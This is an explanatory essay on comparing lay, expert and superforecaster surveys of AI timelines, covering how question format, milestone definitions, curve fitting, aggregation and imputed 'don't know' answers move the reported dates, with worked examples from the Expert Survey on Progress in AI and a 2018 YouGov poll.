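# Why lay and expert AI forecasts are hard to compare across surveys

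## What a comparison between lay and expert forecasts has to hold constant

Surveys about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) ask when AI will reach some milestone, or how likely it is to do so by a given year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 surveys on when machines would match humans in all areas, the first from 1972. Researchers now put such questions to three groups of people, and much of the interest is in how far the groups' forecasts differ.

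Lay respondents, or the public, are people whom a survey recruits without regard to their knowledge of AI or their forecasting record. AI experts work on the technology or study it, but surveys define the group differently. Zhang and colleagues wrote to every author who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, also count economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers as experts. Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Knowing AI and forecasting well are separate skills. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), its respondents have no known talent for forecasting in general.

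Murphy and colleagues found that experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. The median forecast for the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 was 18% among experts and 10% among the public. Superforecasters were close to the experts but expected slightly slower progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. In that study, 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

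Both sides of the argument over whether AI is overhyped can use gaps like these. Someone who trusts the experts concludes that the public has yet to catch up. A sceptic can reply that people who expect little from AI seldom make a career of it, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list this kind of selection among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of events and concludes that all three groups underestimated progress, superforecasters the most and experts the least. All these arguments assume that the groups disagree about AI, when they may only have answered different questions.

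### A forecast as a curve

Someone who has thought about a milestone rarely has a single year in mind, but rather a range of years, some more likely than others. A cumulative distribution function describes this spread as a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. The curve can rise or stay flat but never fall, because anything that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2041.

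High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a survey term for AI that matches or beats humans at most or all work. Ben, an invented respondent, gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compares two ways to ask about such beliefs. A fixed-year question is "How likely is HLMI by 2045?", and Ben answers 50%. A fixed-probability question is "By what year is HLMI 50% likely?", and he answers 2045. If *F*(*t*) is the probability he gives to HLMI by year *t*, the first answer is *F*(2045) and the second is the year *t* at which *F*(*t*) = 0.5. Both answers mark the same point on *F*, so asking about all three of his forecasts in either form should give the same three points.

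In practice, the fixed-probability form produced timelines 57% shorter than the fixed-year form in Zhang and colleagues' survey. Perhaps many people have no settled probability curve in mind and construct one when asked. It is also unclear which form to trust. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) found a slight but consistent advantage for naming the value and asking for the probability, as a fixed-year question does, but a slight advantage is weak support for discarding half the data.

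Analysts also have to estimate the probabilities between a respondent's three answers. For Ben's view of 2060, a straight line between his points at 2045 and 2080 gives 67%. Survey researchers have mostly fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution. Zhang and colleagues warn that this curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it misrepresents anyone who thinks the milestone may never come. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that it has only two adjustable numbers and so cannot, in general, pass through three points. For some respondents it missed the 10% or the 90% answer badly. But the group result barely changed when Adamczewski used curves that matched all three points exactly, and the method of combining individual forecasts affects it much more.

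### From three people to one date

Suppose two more people answer. Ada expects HLMI a little sooner than Ben does, and Cleo thinks it is a very long way off.

| | By 2030 | By 2045 | By 2060 | By 2080 | Year of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 2040 |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | 67% | 90% | 2045 |
| Cleo | 0% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 2150 |
| Averaged curve | 13% | 37% | 50% | 65% | 2060 |
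| Median | 10% | 50% | 67% | 90% | 2045 |

One way to summarize the group's forecasts is to take the median of the three 50% years, which is 2045. Another is to average the three probabilities for each year and find when the average reaches 50%, which is 2060. The two methods produce group forecasts 15 years apart, even though the three people's beliefs are the same.

The difference comes from Cleo's forecast. It affects the median only by being later than Ben's, so the median would be 2045 whether she had said 2050 or 3000. The averaged curve is lower because it includes the low probability she gives to every year this century. Without her, the curve reaches 50% in 2043.

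Averaging the years gives a third answer, 2078, but a single enormous response makes this kind of average useless. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers, asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the median answer is 70 years and the mean is about 784,000.

Taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability, under conditions set out in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*. This does not hold for averages. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that averaging the years always gives a narrower spread than averaging the probabilities.

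The choice of summary can even reverse which group appears to expect faster progress. The averaged curve is above the median in 2030, at 13% against 10%, but well below it by 2045, at 37% against 50%. If Ada, Ben and Cleo were the experts and the public were three people with the same beliefs as them, one research team might report the experts' average while another reported the public's median. Readers would then wrongly conclude that experts expect faster progress than the public until about 2033 and slower progress afterwards. Adamczewski found the same crossing for all six milestones compared in the 2023 data.

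This matters more when the answers are lopsided. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on their 2019 survey, and the 50% year hardly changed. By contrast, when researchers were asked how likely it was that all occupations would be automated by 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of answers near 0% and another near 100%, so the average was close to almost nobody's answer.

Polls that report the share of people who "expect" something use another summary. Two of the three respondents think HLMI is more likely than not by 2060, so a yes-or-no poll would report 67%, while the average probability across all three is 50%. The 39% and 91% in Sacher and colleagues' study are shares of this kind, so they measure how many people hold an expectation but not how confident each person is.

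### What has to match

Before anyone reads a gap between two groups as a difference in belief, six things have to match.

- Both groups must forecast the same milestone in the same words, because a computer scientist who dates the first capable system and an economist who dates its effect on the economy can, as Sarma and colleagues note, both be right.
- Both groups must answer in the same format, and the analyst must reduce each group's answers to one number by the same method.
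- The surveys must fall close together in time, since AI researchers' median date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the surveys of 2022 and 2023.
- "Never", "don't know" and blank answers need the same treatment in both groups, which takes some care when participants in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) typed extreme dates to mean "never" and the analysis in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) left out every year from 9999 on as an outlier.
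- Each sample must resemble the group it stands for, which is hard to establish when, as in Zhang and colleagues' survey, four in five of the people invited do not reply.
- Effort and pay must be comparable, or the gap may partly measure care: the median superforecaster on Murphy and colleagues' panel spent three times as long on each survey as the median member of the public.

Murphy and colleagues designed their panel around a similar list of problems and concede that no survey can fully overcome them. It therefore makes more sense to ask which claims a given flaw undermines than to reject every imperfect comparison, which would leave none.

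### Direction, size and accuracy

People draw three kinds of claims from gaps between lay and expert forecasts. They claim that one group expects faster progress than the other, that the groups differ by a certain number of years or percentage points, or that one group's forecasts are closer to what actually happens. The first claim, about direction, is the most robust and can hold even when flaws in the comparison make the size of the gap meaningless.

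A flawed comparison can sometimes still support a conclusion because the direction of the bias is known. For example, experts might answer a fixed-year question and give a median of 2045, while the public answers a fixed-probability question and gives a median of 2060. Researchers give earlier dates when asked fixed-probability questions. If the public does too, the mismatch has made the gap look smaller, and the true gap is probably more than 15 years, though the data don't show how much more. If the two formats were swapped, the difference in questions might account for the whole 15 years.

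A survey comparison can also correctly show which group forecasts an earlier date when the same distortion affects both groups, even if the size of the gap is wrong. Suppose a badly worded question leads everyone to halve the number of years they would otherwise have given. An expert median of 20 years becomes 10, and a public median of 40 becomes 20. The experts' median is still earlier, but the gap has fallen from 20 years to 10. Any shared distortion that keeps individual answers in their original order also keeps the medians in order, because the same person remains in the middle of each group. It can still reverse the order of the means, since a few stretched answers can raise one mean above the other. If the distortion differs between the groups, the direction of the gap is as unreliable as its size. This would happen if lay respondents took "artificial general intelligence" to mean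 a very good chatbot while experts took it to mean a replacement for all human labour.

Judging accuracy requires the outcome, which no survey contains, and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the milestone has arrived. Even in a well-controlled comparison, a gap between forecasts cannot by itself show which group is right. Once the outcome is known, the direction of the gap is sometimes enough to show which group was closer. If the medians are again 2045 for experts and 2060 for the public, and the milestone arrives in 2029, the experts were closer, and would have been even if the public's true median were 2050 or 2090. If the milestone arrives in 2051, the experts miss by six years and the public by nine. But if a survey fault had moved the public's median from 2055 to 2060, the public's true forecast would have missed by only four years, and the wrong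 group would appear more accurate. The size of the gap therefore matters much more when the outcome falls between the two forecasts than when it falls outside them.

Todd's case is mostly of the easier kind. If progress was faster than nearly everyone forecast, whoever expected less was further off, and the exact size of the gap hardly affects the ranking. It is less clear how far the ranking applies to other forecasts. A single burst of progress can bring many milestones forward at once, so ten milestones reached early are not ten independent tests, and 18 months is a short record for judging forecasts for 2040 or 2060. Murphy and colleagues ask about near and distant dates partly to find out whether people who forecast the near ones accurately tend to hold particular beliefs about the distant ones.

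Even after a question resolves, a forecast's score can be misleading if the question had a hard deadline. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks an event is very likely by 7 July, when it actually happens on 14 July. The forecast scores badly, even though the forecaster's full probability curve over time would have shown that it was nearly right.

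## The Expert Survey on Progress in AI: how wording moves researchers' dates

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In each round, it asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues when machines would reach a long list of milestones. It also randomly assigned researchers to different versions of a question, so the survey tests the effects of wording as well as recording opinion. If researchers answer two versions differently, the cause is the question or chance, since the two groups should hold the same beliefs on average. Comparisons between experts and the public can't isolate the effect of the question in this way, because the people and the questions often change together.

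### Who answered

In 2016 the project wrote to 1,634 researchers with papers at the previous year's NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports replies from 352 of them, or 21%. The 2022 round went to authors from the same two conferences and drew 738 replies. In 2023 the project expanded to six venues, wrote to about 20,000 people, offered them $50 each and received 2,778 replies. The response rate was about 15%, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes as typical or high for a survey of this kind.

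In 2023, women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and people who did their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of it. The second gap probably matters more for the dates, because researchers who studied in Asia expect HLMI sooner. If everyone had replied, the group's forecast would have been slightly earlier.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round, and its subtitle describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". The fullest evidence on wording comes from 2023.

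All these dates show what researchers believed at the time, and the 2023 answers were given less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. They can still be used to study the effect of wording, because the experiment depends on both groups having answered in the same weeks, not on either group having been right.

### One milestone, two formats

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered a question about full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

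The survey also randomly assigned each researcher one of two question formats. Half gave the number of years until a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations. Adamczewski tabulates the answers before any curve-fitting. The "middle 70%" leaves out the lowest and highest 15% of answers.

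| 2023 question | All tasks: median | All tasks: middle 70% | All occupations: median | All occupations: middle 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 5 | 2 to 20 | 40 | 10 to 100 |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | 7 to 50 | 70 | 20 to 200 |
| Years until 90% likely | 50 | 15 to 100 | 100 | 35 to 500 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% | 2% | 0% to 30% |
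| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% to 95% | 10% | 0% to 60% |

Researchers asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 50% likely gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the probability of HLMI at fixed years gave a median of only 30% at 20 years, and their median reached 50% at 40 years. The fixed-year format also doubled the median wait for a 10% chance, from 5 years to 10. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the same ratio after curve-fitting, with a 50% chance in 17 years under one format and 34 under the other.

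The difference may be partly because a fixed-probability question presupposes that the milestone will arrive. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever come can answer 0% to a fixed-year question, but has to invent a date when asked for the year by which HLMI is 90% likely. This can't be the full explanation, because the effect would then appear only among sceptics. Near the sceptical end of each group, HLMI becomes 10% likely in 20 years under one format and 40 under the other. But the median researcher's answer shifted just as much, and near the optimistic end the 50% point still moved from 7 years to 10.

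The size of the effect varies between milestones. For full automation of labour, the 10% point moved only from 40 years to 50. The effect was much larger for retail salespeople. Half of the researchers who saw the fixed-year version gave automation at least a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of those who saw the fixed-probability version put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier.

The size of the format's effect also varies between surveys. In the 2016 round, the fixed-probability format was associated with waits for HLMI about 29% shorter, after adjusting for gender, citations, seniority and region, compared with 57% shorter in Zhang and colleagues' survey. The same format gives later dates in every survey, but no standard correction converts answers from one format to the other.

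Lay people seem to respond to the format in the same way. As part of its work on the 2016 survey, AI Impacts also put forecasting questions to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs. AI Impacts (2017) reports that both workers and researchers gave later dates to fixed-year questions, but calls the evidence modest. Mechanical Turk workers are not a random sample of the public, so this is better evidence for the direction of the effect among lay people than for its size.

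In the 2023 survey, a random half of the researchers received the fixed-year version and gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years, while the other half gave it a 50% chance. If a public survey used one format and an expert survey the other, the same 20-point gap could appear even if the public and experts held the same views. The format each group received would determine which one seemed to expect faster progress. Anyone who compares a public survey with the 2016 round, as researchers did with a 2018 survey of Americans, needs to check the formats first.

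### All tasks against all occupations

The choice between tasks and occupations moved researchers' dates much further than the format did. These are the years by which each round's combined forecast reached 50%:

| Round | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Both definitions concern what is feasible rather than what people will adopt, and both exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

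An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they can also do every job. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and perhaps earlier, since many tasks belong to no occupation. If so, the probability of full automation by any year must be at least as high as the probability of HLMI by that year. But the researchers' median probability was 2% for full automation within 20 years and 30% for HLMI over the same period.

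Fitting a job's tasks together and noticing when something has gone wrong are also tasks, and a machine that needed a person to do them would not be "unaided". Even if a job is in some sense more than its tasks, it is hard to see how that could account for a 69-year gap.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations without endorsing any. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This is unlikely to explain most of the gap. In the raw answers, researchers on average gave HLMI an 18% chance within ten years and full automation 6%. For the instruction alone to explain that difference, they would have had to expect about a two-in-three chance of a major disruption within ten years, even if any disruption ruled out full automation completely.

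The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before forecasting full automation, researchers had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that too. The most common suggestions were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. By this point a respondent has a late date in mind, and full automation can't come before the last occupation is automated. The HLMI question had no such preliminary questions. A version of the survey without them would test this explanation directly.

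Misreadings may also contribute. Based on its tests of the questions, the team thinks some people may picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may answer about adoption despite being told not to.

Even if question order is the cause, it isn't obvious which date deserves more trust. Working through hard cases might make people think more carefully, or it might just anchor them on a late date. The survey's third approach asks researchers how far their own area has come towards human-level performance since they entered it, and extrapolates from their answers. In 2023 this gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. That favours the earlier date a little, although the calculation assumes progress continues at a steady rate, and human-level performance in one area is an easier milestone than HLMI.

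Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year difference as a framing effect, but they describe HLMI with an older definition, under which a machine can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The survey team started from that definition in 2016 and deliberately made it more demanding. The answers are puzzling because the researchers surveyed read the newer definition. Under the older one, a long delay before full automation would be reasonable, since doing most professions as well as a typical person is much easier than doing all of them better and more cheaply.

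Readers usually see only the earlier date. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts admits that its headline forecast "biasedly" leaves out the answers on full automation. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Six gave only the date for HLMI, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. If a public survey produced a median of 2070, a writer who compared it with the experts' 2047 date for HLMI would conclude that experts expected faster progress than the public, while a writer who used their 2116 date for full automation would conclude the opposite.

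### From three answers to a headline date

A researcher whose answers for HLMI match the medians in the fixed-probability group gives it a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to these three points. In this distribution, the likelihood of arrival around time *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), where *k* sets the shape and *θ* the scale. The analysts choose *k* and *θ* by least squares, minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the researcher's probabilities and the curve's at the three points. The method works well for this researcher, since a curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 years gives 10%, 50% and 88%.

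The curve fits some other responses badly. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a researcher thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98% for the same date. Least squares treats this as an error of 10 percentage points, no worse than turning 50% into 60%, but the odds have gone from 9 to 1 to several thousand to one. Adamczewski recommends log loss, which penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Switching to it greatly improved many of the worst individual fits but hardly changed the group's forecast.

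The analysts then average everyone's curves, giving the two question formats equal weight. The average for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 50% in 2047, 24 years after the survey. Researchers given fixed-probability questions reached 50% in about 2040 and those given fixed-year questions in about 2057, so the 2047 date falls between two sets of answers that should have agreed.

The date for full automation relies much more on the fitted curves. Researchers with the fixed-year version gave no probabilities for dates more than 50 years away, and their average probability at 50 years was only 25%. For these researchers, any probability after 2073 comes from extending a gamma curve, yet the headline date is 2116. Answers of 0%, 0% and 5% give very little information about the twenty-second century. Another family of curves would have the same problem, because it would also have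 to extend well beyond the researchers' answers.

### A range instead of a single year

Adamczewski would rather not report a single year at all. His preferred summary is that surveyed experts think it 20% likely that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and 80% likely by 2103. The range comes from pooling the answers to the two questions, so it is not a forecast for full automation of labour alone. He compares it with the results of the original method:

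| Method | 20% likely | 50% likely | 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and occupations pooled, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Tasks only, average of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, average of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

(The published date for occupations is 2116. Adamczewski's version of the original method gives 2110.)

Pooling the two questions moves the middle of the forecast to 2073. Using the median instead of the average narrows the range, because the average is pulled down by researchers who give the milestone almost no chance for a very long time. They keep the average for occupations below 80% until 2843. Adamczewski is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, but has very low confidence in the median, which he chose mainly for convenience.

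The range describes the uncertainty in a combined forecast and leaves out most of the disagreement between individuals. The middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Adamczewski concedes that some of this spread comes from the wording, and that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

An obvious objection to pooling is that no researcher answered the pooled question. If the preliminary questions about surgeons and truck drivers pushed the dates for full automation too late, pooling carries part of that error into the headline estimate. Adamczewski replies that the survey team already pools the two formats, so anyone who rejects pooling on principle should also reject 2047. That is a fair point about headline estimates, but it helps less when comparing experts with the public, because a public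 survey typically asks one question in one format. The right expert figure for that comparison is the raw answer from researchers who got the same question in the same format, even if that means using a quarter of the data.

### Wording effects beside lay-expert gaps

Sacher and colleagues report some of the largest gaps between people inside and outside the AI industry. Besides the 52-point difference over a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, they found that over half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by that year. (Staff and other workers have different jobs, so the two groups were not forecasting quite the same thing.)

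The retail question shows the effect of format in a similar unit. About 85% of researchers given one version and 50% of those given the other thought automation at least as likely as not by 2043, a difference of 35 points. This is not evidence that format explains the gaps in Sacher and colleagues' study, but it suggests that a gap between two separate surveys would have to be very large to rule out a mismatch in format as the main cause.

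Question wording could much more easily account for smaller gaps between experts and the public. Murphy and colleagues' experts and members of the public differed by 8 percentage points on the share of work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. Changing the question format moved researchers' median probability of HLMI within 20 years by 20 points, and switching from tasks to occupations moved it by 28 points. The milestones are too different for an exact comparison, but an 8-point gap would mean very little if the two groups had answered differently worded questions. The gap is meaningful because Murphy and colleagues asked both groups the same questions.

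Real differences of belief can also be larger than the format effect. In 2016, researchers who took their first degree in North America expected HLMI in 74 years, while those who took theirs in Asia expected it in 30. The North Americans' expected wait was still nearly three times as long after the same statistical adjustment that gave the 29% format effect. By 2023 the difference had shrunk, and researchers from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A comparison with "the experts" would therefore depend on which experts replied even if every survey used identical wording.

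### Why the survey keeps every version

AI Impacts defends asking similar questions in several ways as a test of whether answers depend on details that shouldn't matter. Earlier rounds showed that they do, so the team kept all the versions and points out the differences when it reports results. Its own list of the survey's most serious weaknesses begins with the inconsistency of experts' predictions. Using only one version of each question would make the results look tidier by hiding this inconsistency, but it wouldn't make the answers more reliable.

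Repeating the same questions also makes changes over time easier to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for HLMI and full automation both moved earlier, and both changes were statistically significant among researchers given fixed-probability questions. Even the question format that produced later dates in 2023 gave 34 years to HLMI, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for full automation moved 28 years later.

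Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the two equal weight. If AI keeps progressing faster than forecast, fixed-probability answers will score better on many milestones simply because they give earlier dates. Any format that produces earlier dates will do well in a period when most people were too cautious, and badly when most people were too optimistic. To show that it draws out better forecasts, a format would also have to do well on milestones that arrived later than expected.

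## The 2018 survey of Americans set against the 2016 survey of researchers

In June 2018 the polling firm YouGov asked 2,000 American adults how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report median answers of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Both had helped run the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, so they combined the public's answers by the same method and compared the two groups. The combined forecasts put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2026 for the public and 2061 for the researchers.

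In the more recent studies by Murphy and colleagues and by Sacher and colleagues, experts instead expected faster progress than the public did. If the 35-year gap is real, the group expecting faster progress changed from the public to experts in less than a decade.

Two differences between the surveys do little to undermine the comparison. They took place two years apart, but researchers' views hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers alongside those from their own 2019 survey and found 50% dates of 2058 and 2060. The question formats also differed. The whole public sample answered fixed-year questions, while the researchers' 2061 date combines both formats. Fixed-year questions produce later dates, so this difference makes the gap look smaller than it is. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives raw medians of 1% within 10 years, 10% within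 20 and 30% within 40 for researchers who answered fixed-year questions.

### Two definitions of HLMI

The surveys also defined HLMI differently, which is a more serious problem. In the 2018 survey of Americans, it meant machines that could do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human (today)". In the 2016 survey of researchers, it meant machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

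The public's definition allows machines to fall short on some tasks and sets no limit on cost. The words "median human" may also make the standard easier to meet. The median adult cannot remove an appendix or audit a company, so a machine could beat that person at both and still be useless to a hospital or an accounting firm. The definition's only example is asking subtle common-sense questions like those travel agents ask, which may also have made HLMI sound closer.

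Zhang and Dafoe acknowledge that the researchers' survey used a stricter definition, but they doubt that this explains the gap. They think the gap is too large, and they say a pilot survey using the stricter definition gave similar results.

In a July 2017 pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans about "human-level AI", meaning computer systems with "the intelligence of an average human being" that complete tasks or make decisions as successfully as an average person. This definition doesn't require machines to do every task, doesn't mention cost, and only requires them to equal an average person. It is easier to meet than the definition in the main survey, which is itself easier to meet than the one the researchers read. Unless Zhang and Dafoe printed the wrong text, neither of their surveys shows how the public would have answered the researchers' question.

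The pilot's medians were 44% for 2027, 62% for 2037 and 83% for 2067, all lower than in the main survey. People who weighed the definitions carefully should have given the easier milestone a higher probability. Many respondents may have paid little attention to the definition and answered about clever machines in general, but the comparison is weak evidence for this because the samples were different and a year apart.

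### How far a definition can move a date

The claim that a difference in definition can't explain so large a gap is a judgement, and other surveys offer some ways to test it. In 2016, researchers' dates for all tasks and for all occupations were 75 years apart, which shows that the way a survey asks its questions can produce a gap of 35 years. But question order may explain much of that 75-year difference, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a looser definition alone.

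*Forecasting Transformative AI* gives a more direct test. It surveyed people at three AI conferences in July and August 2018, within three months of the YouGov survey. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and that within 50 years it would be able to do 99% of them. Going from "almost all" tasks (90%) to nearly every task (99%) added 25 years. However, the same people answered both questions, starting with the one about 90% of tasks, and having just given a date for that, they would feel some pressure to give a later one for 99%.

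The effect looks smaller when different people read the two definitions. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked a new sample of researchers about machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task". Apart from the words "paid to do that task", this is close to the definition the public read. The researchers' 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the strict definition in 2016.

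Zhang and colleagues also gave the strict definition to 49 people who had answered the 2016 survey. This group's 50% date was 2076, 16 years later than that of the researchers who read the looser definition in the same survey. Some of that difference probably arose because people who had studied in Asia, who tend to expect HLMI sooner, were less likely to answer a second time.

A looser definition seems to bring researchers' dates forward by at most 25 years, which is not enough to close a 35-year gap, and the comparison between 2016 and 2019 shows no such effect. The 2019 survey is probably a better guide than the conference survey because its respondents, like the public, each saw only one definition. Zhang and Dafoe's conclusion therefore looks right, but later surveys support it better than the reasons they gave.

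The remaining words, "paid to do that task", change the standard from an ordinary adult to a working surgeon or accountant. *Forecasting Transformative AI* is the better match on this point, because it compared AI with a typical human. Its median date for a 50% chance of automating 90% of tasks was 2043, still 17 years after the public's date. Two features of the survey probably made that date earlier. It used only fixed-probability questions for these forecasts, and more than a quarter of the completed responses came from attendees of a conference on human-level AI, who expected faster progress than the other respondents.

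### A date before the first year asked about

The first year in the public's questions was 2028, so nobody gave a probability for 2026. That date comes from the fitted gamma curves.

A single gamma curve shows how this happens. With a shape of *k* = 0.5 and a scale of *θ* = 37 years, it gives 54% after 10 years, 70% after 20 and 90% after 50, very close to the public's medians. It reaches 50% after a little over eight years, in 2026. But the same curve gives an 18% chance of HLMI arriving within a year of the survey. YouGov didn't ask about 2019, and it is hard to believe that the typical American thought the chance was nearly one in five. The curve has to rise from zero to 54% in its first ten years, and the choice of a gamma distribution determines its path between those points.

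The researchers' date has a milder form of the same problem. Half of them were asked about fixed years and gave no probabilities for dates after 2056, 40 years away, but the published date is 2061. The other half named a year for a 50% chance, so the researchers' date depends less on the curve.

The extrapolation makes little difference here. Using 2028 as the public's date would narrow the gap only from 35 years to 33. It would still be more accurate to report that the public thought HLMI about as likely as not by 2028, since respondents were asked about that year.

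The curve also leaves out the survey weights, which count some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the online version of Zhang and Dafoe's chapter, attributes this to problems with combining the weights and the bootstrap, a resampling method for estimating margins of error. Strictly, then, the 2026 date applies to the 2,000 respondents, not to American adults. But the weights matter very little here. YouGov had already selected the 2,000 from 2,387 interviews to match the population on gender, age, race and education, and the published answers for 2028 average 54.1% with the weights and 54.4% without.

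### The median that nobody chose

No respondent could have answered 54%. The questionnaire, in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, mentions a slider but lists seven bands, from "very unlikely" (less than 5%) to "very likely" (more than 95%), and an "I don't know" option. Zhang and Dafoe coded the bands as 2.5%, 12.5%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 87.5% and 97.5%.

The 54% comes from the value assigned to people who gave no forecast. About 13% of respondents chose "I don't know" for 2028, 14% for 2038 and 16% for 2068, and a few skipped the questions. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, the analysis replaced these missing forecasts with the weighted average of the rest, which is 54% for 2028.

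When the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, 48% of the sample is at 50% or below. The next 13% are the values of 54% that the analysts inserted for people who declined to answer, so the published median is one of these inserted values. Among people who did answer, the median is in the 40–60% band, which counts as 50%. Excluding the inserted values does not change the medians for 2038 and 2068, which remain 70% and 88%.

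A correction of four percentage points hardly affects the comparison with researchers, but it does affect the claim that the typical American thought HLMI more likely than not within ten years, because that claim depends entirely on the inserted answers. The correction also doesn't show what the people who chose "I don't know" believed.

### Answers near the middle of the scale

A median of 50% can mean either that people have thought about a milestone and consider it as likely as not, or that they have no idea how likely it is. YouGov used the same seven bands for many other events, so the rest of the questionnaire helps to distinguish the two.

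Respondents judged how likely 15 global risks were to occur within ten years. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives average estimates from 45%, for harmful consequences of AI and of synthetic biology, to 69%, for natural disasters. The average for the use of weapons of mass destruction was 49%. Respondents also judged how likely 13 problems in governing AI were to affect large numbers of Americans, with averages between 55% and 69%. The average estimates for US-China cooperation in five areas of AI were between 40% and 48%.

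That makes 33 averages, all between 40% and 69%, for events that have little in common. The 54% average for HLMI by 2028 is near the middle of this range. It seems more plausible that many people used the scale loosely than that Americans thought all these events were roughly as likely as not.

Of the people who gave a forecast for 2028, 32% chose a band below 40%, 23% chose the middle band and 45% chose a band above 60%. If everyone had picked a band at random, about 43% would have landed below the middle, 14% in it and 43% above it, and the average would have been 50%. The real answers are not far from this, though they lean towards the high end. Random answers could help explain why the public's median was so much higher than the researchers' 1%, but they can't explain why so few people chose the low bands.

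The answers for later dates look much less random. For 2068, 48% of those who gave a forecast chose "very likely". Respondents clearly understood that HLMI was more likely to exist in 50 years than in 10. However, the question listed all three periods together, which prompts people to give a higher answer for each later period, and a first answer near the middle of the scale leaves room to do so.

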